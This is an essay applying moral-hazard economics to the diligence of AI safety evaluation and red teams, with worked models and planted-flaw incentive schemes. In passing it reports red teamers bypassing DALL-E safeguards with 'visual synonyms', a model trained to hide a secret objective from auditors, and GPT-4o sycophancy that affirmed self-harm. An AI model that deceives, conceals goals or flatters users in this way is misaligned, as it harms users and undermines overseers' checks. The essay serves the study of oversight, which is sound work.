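# Effort incentives among several internal AI safety evaluation teams

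## Why the effort of evaluation teams is hard to observe

AI developers test new models for dangers before releasing them, and a large developer may have several teams doing this at once. The teams look for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, for bad tendencies such as deceiving users, and for ways around the model's safeguards. Management uses their results to decide whether to release the model, but usually has only a rough idea of how hard each team looked.

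A hypothetical developer has three such teams, and each has three weeks to find out whether a new model would help an amateur attack a hospital's computer network. The first team uses all three weeks, changes its approach whenever the model refuses, and builds extra tools for the model when it gets stuck. The second runs a standard set of 500 tasks, reads a sample of the answers and stops after four days. The third starts the same set on a Friday evening, looks at the score on Monday and goes back to a project it likes better. All three report that they found nothing serious. The reports are nearly identical, so the head of safety, who has a release date to meet, cannot tell from them what each team did.

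### What the teams do

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's safety-relevant abilities or tendencies. Many evaluations are fixed lists of questions or tasks with a score at the end. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. The two terms overlap. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop on AI testing that the field has no agreed best practice for red teaming and that people often use the term for any attempt to measure what a model can do.

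In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how the company organises this testing. Internal staff generally make the first choice of areas to test, because they have seen early results and know what the new model should be able to do. They also pick the testers, decide whether to give them the model with or without its safeguards, and tell them how to record findings, often with the prompt, the model's output and a risk rating. When red teamers testing the image generator DALL-E found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that without some way to turn findings into fixes, the exercise becomes a performance. That would probably weaken testers'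 motivation.

Developers also use evaluation results to make more formal decisions. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, developers assess risks against thresholds that they often define by evaluation results, and crossing a threshold requires action such as new safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the procedure for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each red team member gets the model to fulfil over time. It uses these curves to estimate the risk of misuse, and does not deploy the model if the estimate is above the threshold.

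This calculation depends on how hard the red teamers work. A red teamer who works at half effort needs more hours for each success, or never succeeds, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore include as an explicit premise of their safety argument that the members of the red team are "well-incentivized". If that premise is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the rest of the calculation is correct.

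### Why a clean report reveals so little

Diligence is the effort a team puts into finding flaws, expressed here as the probability that the team finds a flaw that is there. Suppose one new model in five has a serious flaw and teams never raise a false alarm. A team with a diligence of 90% will then report 82 models out of 100 as clean (the 80 sound ones and 2 flawed ones that it missed). A team with a diligence of 30% will report 94 as clean.

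Over five releases, the careful team produces only clean reports 37% of the time, and the careless team does so 73% of the time. To tell them apart, management would need a long run of releases with the same people and the same kind of model throughout, which AI developers do not have.

Yet the careful team's clean report lowers the chance that the model has the flaw from 20% to 2.4%, while the careless team's lowers it only to 14.9%. Management can't tell which number applies unless it already knows how diligent the team was.

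Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related calculation for fixed lists of prompts. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that answers one prompt in a hundred harmfully would give no harmful answers on a list of that length only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At one harmful answer in a thousand, the model would produce a clean result 59.4% of the time, and at one in ten thousand, 94.9%. Kaur had to assume these rates because published estimates are sparse, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A clean result is weaker evidence about the rare, catastrophic harms that developers worry about most than about common ones.

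Kaur gives two reasons to distrust the number of prompts sent as a measure of effort. First, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the previous answer, has made only one attempt. Second, prompts that are variations on one another carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. With families of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of just 0.1 within each family, a list of 520 is worth about 153 independent ones. A team that wanted to look busy could inflate its count by producing thousands of paraphrases in an afternoon.

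Kaur proposes a positive control, in which the team tests its procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and shows how often the procedure brings that ability out. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. A control would help a good deal, but a team could run the procedure more carefully on the reference model than on the model about to ship.

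A team that misses a problem has not necessarily been lazy. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models which fail a task without tools often succeed once testers give them better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that red teams with limited access or resources often overlook bugs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then had several teams investigate without telling them what it was. Several teams found the objective, but the team without access to the training data did not, and nobody could tell from its answer whether it had worked less hard than the others.

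### Hidden effort and the team's stake

Hidden effort is effort that management cannot observe and so cannot reward directly. It creates what economists call moral hazard, where workers have an incentive to do less than management wants because they find effort burdensome and management cannot see it. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks down. The owner can see how long the machine ran, which also depends on luck, but not the repairman's effort. The best the owner can do is pay more for a longer run. In Holmstrom's numerical example, the repairman then puts in half the effort he would if the owner could watch him. That fraction depends on the numbers Holmstrom chose, but he proves more generally that if a worker dislikes both effort and risk, the owner would still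 like the worker to try harder even under the best available pay scheme.

Management at an AI developer is worse off than the owner of the machine, which eventually breaks at a time everyone can observe, because a flaw in a model can stay hidden for a long time. Singapore AISI notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies only after deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Ordinary users could run into that flaw, but a weakness that only a skilled attacker would look for may never be found, or the attacker may find it and not report it. Even when a flaw is discovered, the team can truthfully say that careful evaluators miss things too.

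How much a team slackens under these conditions, if it does, depends on its stake, meaning what the team itself gains when a flaw is caught, as opposed to what the organisation gains. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which deals with AI agents checking each other's work and takes its theory from the economics of human teams, puts the problem in one line of algebra. Let Y be the value of the joint output, e one member's effort, c(e) the cost of that effort to the member, and α the share of the output that the member receives. The trouble arises when

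α · ∂Y/∂e < c′(e) < ∂Y/∂e

A little more effort would benefit the group more than it burdens the member who makes it, but the member's own share of the benefit is smaller than that burden. Suppose another week of testing burdens a team by 10 units and spares the developer 40 units of expected harm. If the team's stake is a fifth of the developer's, it gains only 8 units, less than the burden of 10, so it stops a week early. When there are several people or teams, they also free-ride, doing less than is best for the organisation because they get the same benefit from others' work. Holmstrom (1982) analyses that case in *Moral Hazard in Teams*.

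Evaluators can even have an incentive not to find problems. Clymer and colleagues point out that red team members may be employees who own shares in the developer and would rather not get in the way of a release. They may also get bored. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that management can press internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

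None of this shows that evaluators shirk. Many of them presumably took the job because they want to find dangerous flaws, and a team of such people has a large stake in the work under any pay scheme. But management cannot tell from what teams hand in which ones are motivated this way and which ones shirk.

### How the teams relate to one another

In the invented case, all three teams test for the same risk. Once one team finds the flaw, the developer knows about it, and a second discovery adds little. Each team can therefore tell itself that another team will probably catch what it misses.

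A developer can also divide the risks among teams. Ahmad and colleagues list natural sciences, cybersecurity, bias, and violence and self-harm among the areas that a red-teaming effort might cover. If only one team covers cybersecurity and it overlooks a flaw there, the biology team can't make up for it by working harder. Each team can therefore rely less on the others, and if the flaw surfaces later, management knows whose area it was. The teams may still affect each other's effort, for instance if the cybersecurity team expects the biology results to delay the release anyway.

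When one team reviews another's work, the reviewers may read the logs, question the method and repeat some of the tests. This makes part of the first team's effort visible, which gives that team a reason to be careful. But the first team also knows that others will check its work, and the reviewers know that a competent team has already done it, so each may rely on the other. Much depends on what the reviewers can see. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) distinguishes a blinded second check, in which the second inspector does not see the first one's results, from a non-blinded check, in which those results are visible. Hospitals use both when two nurses work out the same dose or two radiologists read the same X-ray.

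### What a second and a third team should add

Cymek presents the usual argument for having several teams test the same risk as a calculation. Suppose one inspector catches 70% of flaws. A second inspector, equally good and fully independent, misses 30% of the flaws the first one missed, which leaves 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so together they catch 91%. A third reduces the missed share to 2.7% and raises the share caught to 97.3%. In general, n independent teams that each have diligence d catch a share of 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

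The calculation assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so that each team catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each team catches 45%. Each team still catches 70% on average, but the teams now tend to miss the same flaws, so two teams together catch about 85% and three catch about 92%, which is about what two independent teams would catch.

Teams' errors can be much more strongly correlated than that when they share evaluation infrastructure, which is the test environments, task sets, automated graders, logs and computing capacity that teams use to run their evaluations. If all three teams at the invented developer rely on one automated grader, and it marks working attack code as harmless, all three will report a clean result however long they worked.

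The other assumption is that effort does not change when management adds a team. Cymek doubts this for people in general, because inspectors usually know that someone else is doing the same job. They may work less hard on a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. They may also work harder, to outshine a colleague or make up for a weak one. The drop in effort need not be enormous to cancel the benefit of adding a team. If the arrival of a second team lowers each team's catch rate from 70% to 45%, the two together catch just under 70%, so the developer pays for two teams and catches no more than it did with one. With three teams, the break-even catch rate is about 33% each.

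A head of safety who receives three clean reports cannot tell from them how diligent the teams were, yet the remaining risk depends heavily on that diligence. If one model in five has the flaw and the teams' errors are independent, the remaining risk is 0.7% when each team has a diligence of 70%, and 7.9% when each has slipped to 30%.

No published study appears to have measured diligence across several evaluation teams inside one AI developer, so the evidence has to come from formal models, experiments and other lines of work where people check the same thing twice. The questions to answer are how one team's diligence changes when searching becomes easier or harder for the others, and how it changes when all the teams use the same infrastructure.

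## How one team's effort depends on the others' costs

Suppose one of a developer's evaluation teams loses half its computing budget, which makes each further day of searching for a flaw harder. The other teams may respond by searching more or less, depending on what they want. A team that mainly wants somebody to catch the flaw has a reason to make up for some of the lost work. A team that mainly fears looking careless beside its colleagues can search a little less, because they are now less likely to find what it missed. Economists have studied both motives, usually starting from the simpler problem of how to reward people for joint work.

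### Why sharing out the output is not enough

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom considers a group whose members each choose how hard to work. Nobody can observe these choices, only the group's total output, so rewards can depend only on that total. He proves that no rule for sharing out exactly the whole output can lead every member to work efficiently, that is, to choose efforts that make output minus everybody's cost of effort as large as possible.

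At the efficient level of effort, one more unit adds as much to output as it costs the team that makes it. A team will therefore work that hard only if it keeps all of the extra output, and two or more teams cannot each keep all of it. Take two teams whose efforts add to output one for one, where an effort of a costs a team a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, for an output of 2. If the teams split the output equally, each keeps half of what it adds, so each stops at an effort of 0.5 and the output is only 1.

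Adding sudden penalties to the pay rule does not help either. Suppose any one of three teams can save 10 units of effort by slackening slightly, and that near the efficient level this also lowers output by about 10. To deter this, the rule must cut the slackening team's pay by at least 10. Nobody can tell which team slackened, so the rule must cut all three teams' pay, by at least 30 in total. But if the rule shares out all output, total pay can fall only by about 10, so at least one team would lose less than 10 and gain by slackening.

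The solution is to let someone outside the group, whom economists call the principal, keep the difference. The principal is usually the owner or employer. Under Holmstrom's rule, the principal pays each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus must exceed that member's cost of effort, and the bonuses together must total less than the efficient output. In the two-team example, a bonus of 0.9 each would work. A team that works at the efficient level keeps 0.4 after its effort cost of 0.5, while a team that does slightly less loses the whole bonus. Holmstrom concludes that running such schemes is one of the principal's main jobs, and that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers should have an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, adds that without a principal the threat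 to discard output that falls short might not be credible, since a group that had produced 99 units instead of 100 would be unlikely to throw them all away.

The scheme fails if each team expects the other to do nothing, because reaching an output of 2 alone would cost a team 2 for a bonus of 0.9. Rasmusen also points out that the scheme depends on certainty. If luck affects output, or if members do not know exactly where the threshold is, slacking a little makes losing the bonus only a little more likely, and free-riding returns. Luck plays a large part in safety evaluation, so the scheme would work poorly there. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the scheme does not generally lead members who dislike risk to work efficiently.

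*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) mentions repeated dealings as another way around the theorem, since people who expect to keep working together can sustain bonuses that no court would enforce. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a rule that shares out exactly the whole output can still be efficient if the organisation measures output in enough separate ways. For two teams that each choose a single level of effort, this generally takes at least three measures.

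### What "output" and "share" mean for salaried teams

The joint output of evaluation teams is the harm they prevent by catching flaws in time. The teams draw salaries and do not divide this output among themselves, so a team's share means its stake in preventing harm, which need not be financial. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from narrow pay for performance to a broader view, in which firms make extensive use of non-financial instruments in their incentive systems.

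Promotion and reputation outside the firm are two such instruments. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that people on a fixed wage may work hard because they want future employers to think well of them. An evaluator who finds a weakness that becomes well known can expect better job offers. Management can also blame a team for a flaw discovered after release. Evaluators may also care whether the model hurts anyone.

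Holmstrom's theorem does not strictly rule out efficient effort when concern or blame motivates the teams. A dollar paid to one team cannot also be paid to another, but two teams can both care about the whole of the same harm, and management can hold both fully responsible for missing it. Their stakes can therefore add up to more than the organisation's own gain. The theorem's logic still applies, because a team has a reason to work efficiently only if its own stake is as large as the gain to everybody together, and for most teams it is probably smaller.

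In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Yu and Pant (2026) model concern for the group as loyalty, which makes members value their colleagues' success and find their own effort less of a burden. In their simulations, the typical effort of very loyal members was about 15 times that of members with little loyalty. Yu and Pant built this effect into the model, so the figure is weak evidence about real evaluators. They also overstate Holmstrom's result when they summarise it as universal shirking, since each team in the example with equal shares still made half the efficient effort.

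### Two teams that want the flaw caught

A small model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how one team's costs affect another's effort. Teams 1 and 2 independently look for the same flaw with diligence e₁ and e₂. Their costs are c₁·e₁²/2 and c₂·e₂²/2, so each additional unit of diligence costs a team more than the last. Each team gains B if either finds the flaw, where B already accounts for the chance that there is no flaw.

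Extra diligence by team 1 makes a difference only when team 2 misses the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − e₂. Team 1 therefore keeps raising its diligence until

B(1 − e₂) = c₁·e₁

and team 2 does the same with the numbers swapped. With B = 1 and a cost of 2, a team working alone chooses a diligence of 0.50 and so catches half of all flaws. When a second team with the same cost joins it, both choose 0.333. Together they catch 0.556 of the flaws. They would catch 0.75 if each had stayed at 0.50.

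If team 2's cost rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because its best engineer has left, the team cuts its diligence from 0.333 to 0.143. Team 1's cost stays the same, but it raises its diligence from 0.333 to 0.429. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes, because one team works more when the other works less. The share caught still falls from 0.556 to 0.510, because team 1 adds only half as much diligence as team 2 drops. In general, team 1 adds B/c₁ units of diligence for every unit that team 2 drops.

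Solving the two conditions together gives

e₁ = B(c₂ − B) / (c₁c₂ − B²)

which holds as long as both costs are above B. Team 1's diligence rises with c₂ throughout that range. If team 2's cost became so high that it gave up altogether, team 1 would go back to 0.50. The second team thus adds only 5.6 percentage points to the share caught when its cost is 2, and 1 point when its cost is 4.

### Easing off and free-riding

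The drop from 0.50 to 0.333 is not necessarily free-riding. Suppose the organisation, like each team, gains 1 when someone catches the flaw. A manager who set both teams' diligence and counted their costs would also choose 0.333 for each. Raising both to 0.50 would add 0.194 to the share caught but 0.278 to the teams' costs. The manager would also want the shift that follows when team 2's cost doubles, because it moves work to the team that can now do it at lower cost.

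Free-riding begins when the stakes are smaller than the organisation's gain. If each of two teams has a stake of 0.5, the stakes add up to exactly what the organisation gains, as in Holmstrom's shared-out budget. Each team then chooses an effort of 0.20, and together they catch 36% of the flaws. One team with the full stake would catch 50%, so the developer would catch fewer flaws if it hired a second team and split responsibility between the two.

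The two teams with half the stake each also spend less effort, at a combined cost of 0.08 compared with 0.25 for the single team. If a catch is worth only 1 to everyone together, that saving outweighs the extra missed flaws. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the developer, and once a catch is worth more than about 1.2 to everyone together, the single team with the full stake does better. A manager who sees a team ease off after a second one arrives can't tell whether anything is wrong without knowing how large the teams' stakes are compared with the harm.

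### Adding more teams

With B = 1 and a cost of 2 for every team, each additional team increases the share of flaws caught, but only by a little. Three teams choose a diligence of 0.268 each and together catch 0.608 of the flaws. Ten teams choose 0.135 each and catch 0.766, slightly more than two teams would catch if each worked as hard as a team does alone.

Adding a team can make a system less safe. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) studies several people who each guard the same system against errors and who all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through. As the group grows, each person becomes more likely to miss an error. If a small reduction in effort relieves most of the burden, people reduce their effort only slightly, and the extra person makes the system safer. Otherwise, they reduce their effort so much that more errors get through than before.

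The two-team model can reproduce this. If both teams' cost falls from 2 to 1.2, one team alone catches 0.833 of the flaws, while two teams choose a diligence of 0.455 each and together catch only 0.702. Raising team 2's cost from 1.2 to 4 then improves the result, because team 1 raises its diligence to 0.789 and the share caught rises to 0.801. Teams with lower costs respond more strongly to one another, so a second team does the most harm where the first was already doing well. When Cheng's condition is applied to costs of this form, an extra team helps only while each team's diligence is below one half.

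These results depend on the shape of the cost curve, which nobody has measured for AI evaluators. For instance, a team might find the first 80% of diligence almost effortless, because it consists of running a standard set of tasks, and the rest very burdensome. Such a team would hardly change its effort if a second team were added.

### Two teams that fear being shown up

The direction reverses if the teams mainly worry about how they compare. Suppose a team earns 0.4 when it finds the flaw itself, in praise or better prospects, and loses 0.6 when the other team finds a flaw that it missed. It gains nothing merely because somebody caught the flaw. Extra diligence by team 1 now brings the 0.4 and also protects it from embarrassment, which threatens it only if team 2 finds the flaw. Team 1 stops at

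0.4 + 0.6·e₂ = c₁·e₁

When both costs are 2, each team chooses a diligence of 0.286. A team working alone would choose 0.20, so here a second team makes the first more careful. If team 2's cost rises to 4, its diligence falls to 0.136, and team 1's falls to 0.241. The teams' efforts are strategic complements, meaning that each team works more when the other does. The share caught drops from 0.490 to 0.344, compared with a drop from 0.556 to 0.510 among teams that wanted the flaw caught. The drop is much larger here because team 1 doesn't make up for team 2's lower diligence.

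Rasmusen describes a model by the economist Farrell in which managers behave this way. A firm's manager can pick one of two production methods at random or make the effort to investigate which is cheaper. His shareholders see only the final cost of production. In Rasmusen's numbers, they must pay a lone manager 4,185 units to get him to investigate, compared with an ordinary wage of 1. If a rival firm faces the same choice, the shareholders can threaten to punish their manager severely whenever the rival finds a cheap method and he does not. Each manager then investigates in case the other finds a cheap method, and his shareholders pay only 2.72. The saving depends on an unlimited punishment, which Rasmusen calls boiling in oil, and no developer can threaten its staff with anything close to that.

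Fear of embarrassment also gives the teams a common interest in slacking. With the rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, both teams would be better off if neither looked for flaws, because when one team finds a flaw, it often hurts the other. Two teams that work in the same building and release models together several times a year might tacitly agree not to look.

Real evaluators probably have both motives, and the model can combine them. Let B be what a team gains when anybody catches the flaw, s the credit for finding it itself, and b the embarrassment when the other team finds what it missed. Team 1's condition becomes

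B + s + (b − B)·e₂ = c₁·e₁

When the other team's costs rise, a team works harder if it cares more about a catch (b) than about being shown up (B), less if the reverse is true, and the same amount if the two are equal. The credit s raises diligence without changing the direction of this response, provided the team receives it whether or not the other team also finds the flaw. Credit that goes only to the sole finder is worth less as the other team becomes more diligent, which makes the teams' efforts more like substitutes.

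Blame can also work in either direction. Blaming both teams for a flaw they both missed has the same effect as B, since either team could have prevented the blame by finding the flaw. Blaming one team for missing a flaw that the other found has the same effect as b, but management can do this only if it knows that both teams tested for the same thing.

### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

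How the teams' work combines matters as much as their motives. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways that individual contributions to a shared good can combine, and Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to the security of computer systems. Varian illustrates them with a city's defences. If builders all work on a single wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If the wall has low places, an enemy will come over at the lowest, so safety depends on the smallest effort, or the weakest link. If there are several walls one behind another, only the highest matters, so safety depends on the largest effort, or the best shot.

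Several teams that search independently for the same flaw come close to the total-effort case. If each hour of searching has the same chance of finding a flaw that is still there, the chance of missing it depends only on the teams' total hours. Varian also assumes that each team's cost per hour is constant, whereas in the two-team model extra diligence became increasingly costly. His result is therefore more extreme, with the team that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing all the searching.

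For example, suppose both teams gain 1 from a catch, and a unit of search costs team A 0.25 and team B 0.5. Each unit cuts the share of flaws still missed to about 37% of its previous level. Team A searches until the two teams miss only 25% of flaws, and team B does nothing. If team A's cost then rises to 0.6, team A stops and team B does all the searching, even though team B's own cost hasn't changed. Team B searches only until 50% of flaws are still missed.

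The team with the higher cost may also end up doing the work. Suppose team A can still search at a cost of 0.25 but gains only 0.4 from a catch, while team B has a cost of 0.5 and gains 1. Team B has the higher ratio of gain to cost and does all the searching, although team A could do the same job at half the cost. In an AI developer, this might happen when the group with the best tools is focused on other projects and a small group of worried researchers with poor tools does the searching instead.

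Adding teams does little good in Varian's version. If the teams are all alike, the total amount of searching stays the same however many there are, even though more people benefit from it. If their costs differ, adding teams makes it more likely that one has a low cost of searching, and that team raises the total.

Varian also considers what happens when one contributor chooses its effort first and the other sees that choice before choosing its own. In the total-effort case, this never makes the system more reliable and sometimes makes it less so, because the first contributor can do little and leave the rest to the second. The same is true in the two-team model. With B = 1 and costs of 2, a team that could visibly commit to an effort level first would choose zero, knowing that the other would then raise its effort to 0.50. Evaluation teams cannot easily show each other how hard they work,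 but a team can make a similar commitment by assigning one junior person to the job and letting everyone know.

The best-shot model suits a flaw so obscure that only the most thorough search might find it. Varian treats this case like the total-effort case, in which one team works and the others rely on it. Hirshleifer finds that the tendency to contribute too little to a shared good is especially strong when only the best shot counts and much milder when the weakest link determines the outcome.

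The weakest-link case arises when each team guards against a different threat. Suppose one team tests for dangerous biology and another for hacking, and a failure in either would be equally disastrous. Neither team gains by being more careful than the other, so each matches the other's effort up to the level it would choose alone. Many levels of effort are therefore equilibria, including zero, but Varian considers the highest the most likely because everyone prefers it. The team with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets that level. If team A alone would stop with 25% of flaws remaining, and team B with 50%, both stop at 50%. If team B's cost rises from 0.5 to 0.8, both stop at 80%. Adding teams with varied costs makes the system less reliable in this case, because it becomes more likely that one of them has very high costs.

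*The O ring theory* treats a related case, in which a single failure spoils the whole product. If the employer punishes the entire team whenever anyone shirks, no one can free-ride on the others' efforts. Few evaluation programmes fit this description exactly, because catching a biology flaw is still worthwhile even if a hacking flaw gets through. Where the two harms add up, neither team has a reason to react to the other's costs. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) extends the theory to intermediate cases, in which the smallest or largest effort counts for more than the others without alone determining the result. Most real divisions of testing work presumably fall in that range.

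Together, the models predict that a team's diligence falls as other teams' costs rise if the team worries more about being shown up than it values a problem being caught by any team, or if the result is only as good as the worst team's work. Diligence can also fall if one team's results make another's search more productive. For instance, once a red team has broken an AI model's safeguards, a second team can more easily measure what the model can do without them. In every case, the team responds only if it knows or suspects that the others' costs have risen.

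Costs can also rise for all teams at once, for example when shared tools fail. Each team then reduces its effort because its own cost is higher, whatever it expects the others to do.

### What people do when a partner's costs rise

Laboratory experiments support some of these predictions, though none of them involved people looking for flaws. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that when subjects contributed one after another, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions for all three cases. When subjects chose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, they came only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal, according to the version published in 1989. Evaluation teams whose effort is hidden are closer to the second situation.

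Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer’s Dilemma*, varied the partner's costs directly. In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one person volunteers at a cost to themselves, and further volunteers add nothing. The 144 students in the experiment played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners each time. Everyone in a group received a dollar if someone volunteered. Volunteering cost some students 20 cents and others 60.

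In pairs who knew each other's costs, students with a low cost (20 cents) volunteered 51.4% of the time when their partner's cost was also low, and 91.9% of the time when it was high (60 cents). High-cost students also volunteered more often when their partner's cost was high (37.0%) than when it was low (15.7%). This is a strong pattern of strategic substitutes. The effect disappeared in pairs who did not know each other's costs. Healy and Pate's averages imply that low-cost students in those pairs volunteered about 80% of the time when their partner's cost was low and about 77% when it was high.

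The result was less obvious in advance than it may seem, because the game also has an equilibrium in which the player with the higher cost volunteers more often. Healy and Pate (2018) consider it in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer’s dilemma experiment*. Both players choose at random, which each is willing to do only if the other volunteers at the rate that makes volunteering and waiting equally good. With the experiment's numbers, a player whose partner has a cost of 20 cents must volunteer 80% of the time, and one whose partner has a cost of 60 cents only 40%. The students did the opposite, which fits the more intuitive equilibrium in which the player with the lowest cost volunteers.

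The rate of volunteering also depended on group size, falling from 51.4% in pairs to 25.9% in groups of six when everyone had a low cost and knew it. Goeree, Holt and Smith, in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found lower rates in larger groups. Theory also predicts that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer, but Healy and Pate report that an earlier version of that study found no support for this.

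The experiments are only suggestive for evaluation teams. A student who volunteered was certain to produce the benefit, and learned at the end of each round whether the group had received it. An evaluator, however, may search hard and find nothing, and may never learn whether there was anything to find. The students also risked no embarrassment if somebody else volunteered, and the wish to avoid such embarrassment is the motive that would reverse the effect.

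### When findings seldom change decisions

Majumdar and colleagues' worry about red teaming that leads to no fixes is simple to express in the two-team model. A team that wants to prevent harm benefits from finding a flaw only if management then acts on it. If management acts with probability q, the team's stake falls from B to q·B, and its diligence falls as a result.

With B = 1 and costs of 2, each of two teams chooses an effort of 0.333 if management always acts on what they find. If management acts half the time, each chooses 0.20 and together they catch 0.36 of the flaws. The developer then fixes half of those, or 0.18 of all flaws. It would have fixed 0.278 if the teams had kept their effort at 0.333, so ignoring findings also leaves flaws unfixed because the teams no longer find them. If management acts on one finding in ten, each team's effort falls to 0.048 and the developer fixes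 fewer than 1% of flaws. In Varian's version, too, effort depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, so halving the value of a finding has the same effect as doubling the cost of searching for it.

Teams respond to what they believe about q, and they have little evidence about it. A team that sees one serious finding set aside before a release may conclude that this is normal and work less on the next model. It then finds fewer problems, and management may take the shorter list as a sign that the tests were never very important. Cheng's model contains a similar multiplier, the chance that there is an error. Evaluators who have seen many clean reports may come to think that flaws are rare, which gives them less reason to look.

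Ignoring findings can reverse how teams react to each other. Suppose a team gains 0.8 when anyone catches the flaw and loses 0.4 when the other team finds what it missed. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team works harder when the other team's costs rise. If management acts on only one finding in four but still compares the teams, the gain falls to 0.2 while the loss stays at 0.4. The team then works less hard when the other team's costs rise, so both teams reduce their effort.

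## Rewards and tests that can restore effort

Management can try to raise the teams' effort by raising their stakes, but it has to tie pay to something it can see, which is mostly their reports. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) asks how to motivate someone to check when checking is burdensome and only the checker sees the result. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same name illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night and report any mismatch. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob can report one without counting the money. If she pays for each night without a mismatch, he can report that all is well without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie or to count. The same is true of a salaried evaluation team, except for any stake of its own in the results.

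### Planted flaws

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

An AI developer could do the same with planted flaws, which are defects it inserts to see whether a team finds them. Suppose testing a model properly takes a team 1 unit of effort and reveals any flaw, and management plants a flaw in one model in ten. Under Rahman's formula, the team receives 10 units for reporting a planted flaw and 1.11 for correctly reporting a clean model. A team that tests every model receives an average of 2 units per model, which leaves 1 after subtracting its effort. A team that skips the tests also averages 1, whether it always reports a clean model or always reports a flaw. If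 management raises both rewards slightly, testing becomes the best choice.

Taken literally, Ann's deal would leave Bob unpaid on a night when a waiter stole from the till and Bob reported it. A developer would therefore also have to pay for reports of real flaws, which it can do if the team proves them, for instance with a prompt that reliably makes the model misbehave. Once teams have to prove every flaw, management no longer needs to pay for clean reports, because that payment only serves to discourage false alarms.

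Rahman points out that covert tests are common. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors, and retailers send in mystery shoppers. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrolling officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount.

Planted flaws also make a team's effort less dependent on what other teams do. Take two teams with a cost of 2, as in the two-team model, but a stake of only 0.2 each. Each chooses a diligence of 0.09, and together they catch 17% of flaws. If management now plants a flaw in one model in ten and pays each team 8 for finding it, the expected reward for full diligence rises by 0.8, and team 1 stops at

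0.2(1 − e₂) + 0.8 = 2·e₁

Both teams then choose an effort of 0.45 and together catch 70% of real flaws, if the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. The 0.8 in a team's pay doesn't shrink when the other team works harder, so neither team can free-ride on that part.

The reward has to be larger when flaws are planted less often. Rahman's most ambitious results, in which management almost never needs to run a test, require unlimited payments. He shows that if payments have a ceiling, the scheme works only when that ceiling, multiplied by how much shirking changes what management observes, is at least as large as the gain from shirking. In the example with a testing cost of 1, a ceiling of 5 on the bonus would force management to plant flaws in at least one model in five. Each planted flaw takes up testing time, and the developer must ensure that the doctored copy never ships.

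Rahman acknowledges that the scheme also breaks down if the people who know about a test tell the person being tested. At an AI developer, the engineer who planted a flaw might mention it to the red team over lunch, or one team might find the flaw and tell another. Giving each team a different flaw to find would prevent only the second kind of leak.

### Plants that people can recognise

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, which makes them less likely to report the ones that do appear. Many airports have therefore long used threat image projection, software that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they caught the planted threats. At many airports, those who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to work.

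For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 such images. They judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these faults in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed the weapon in a bag.

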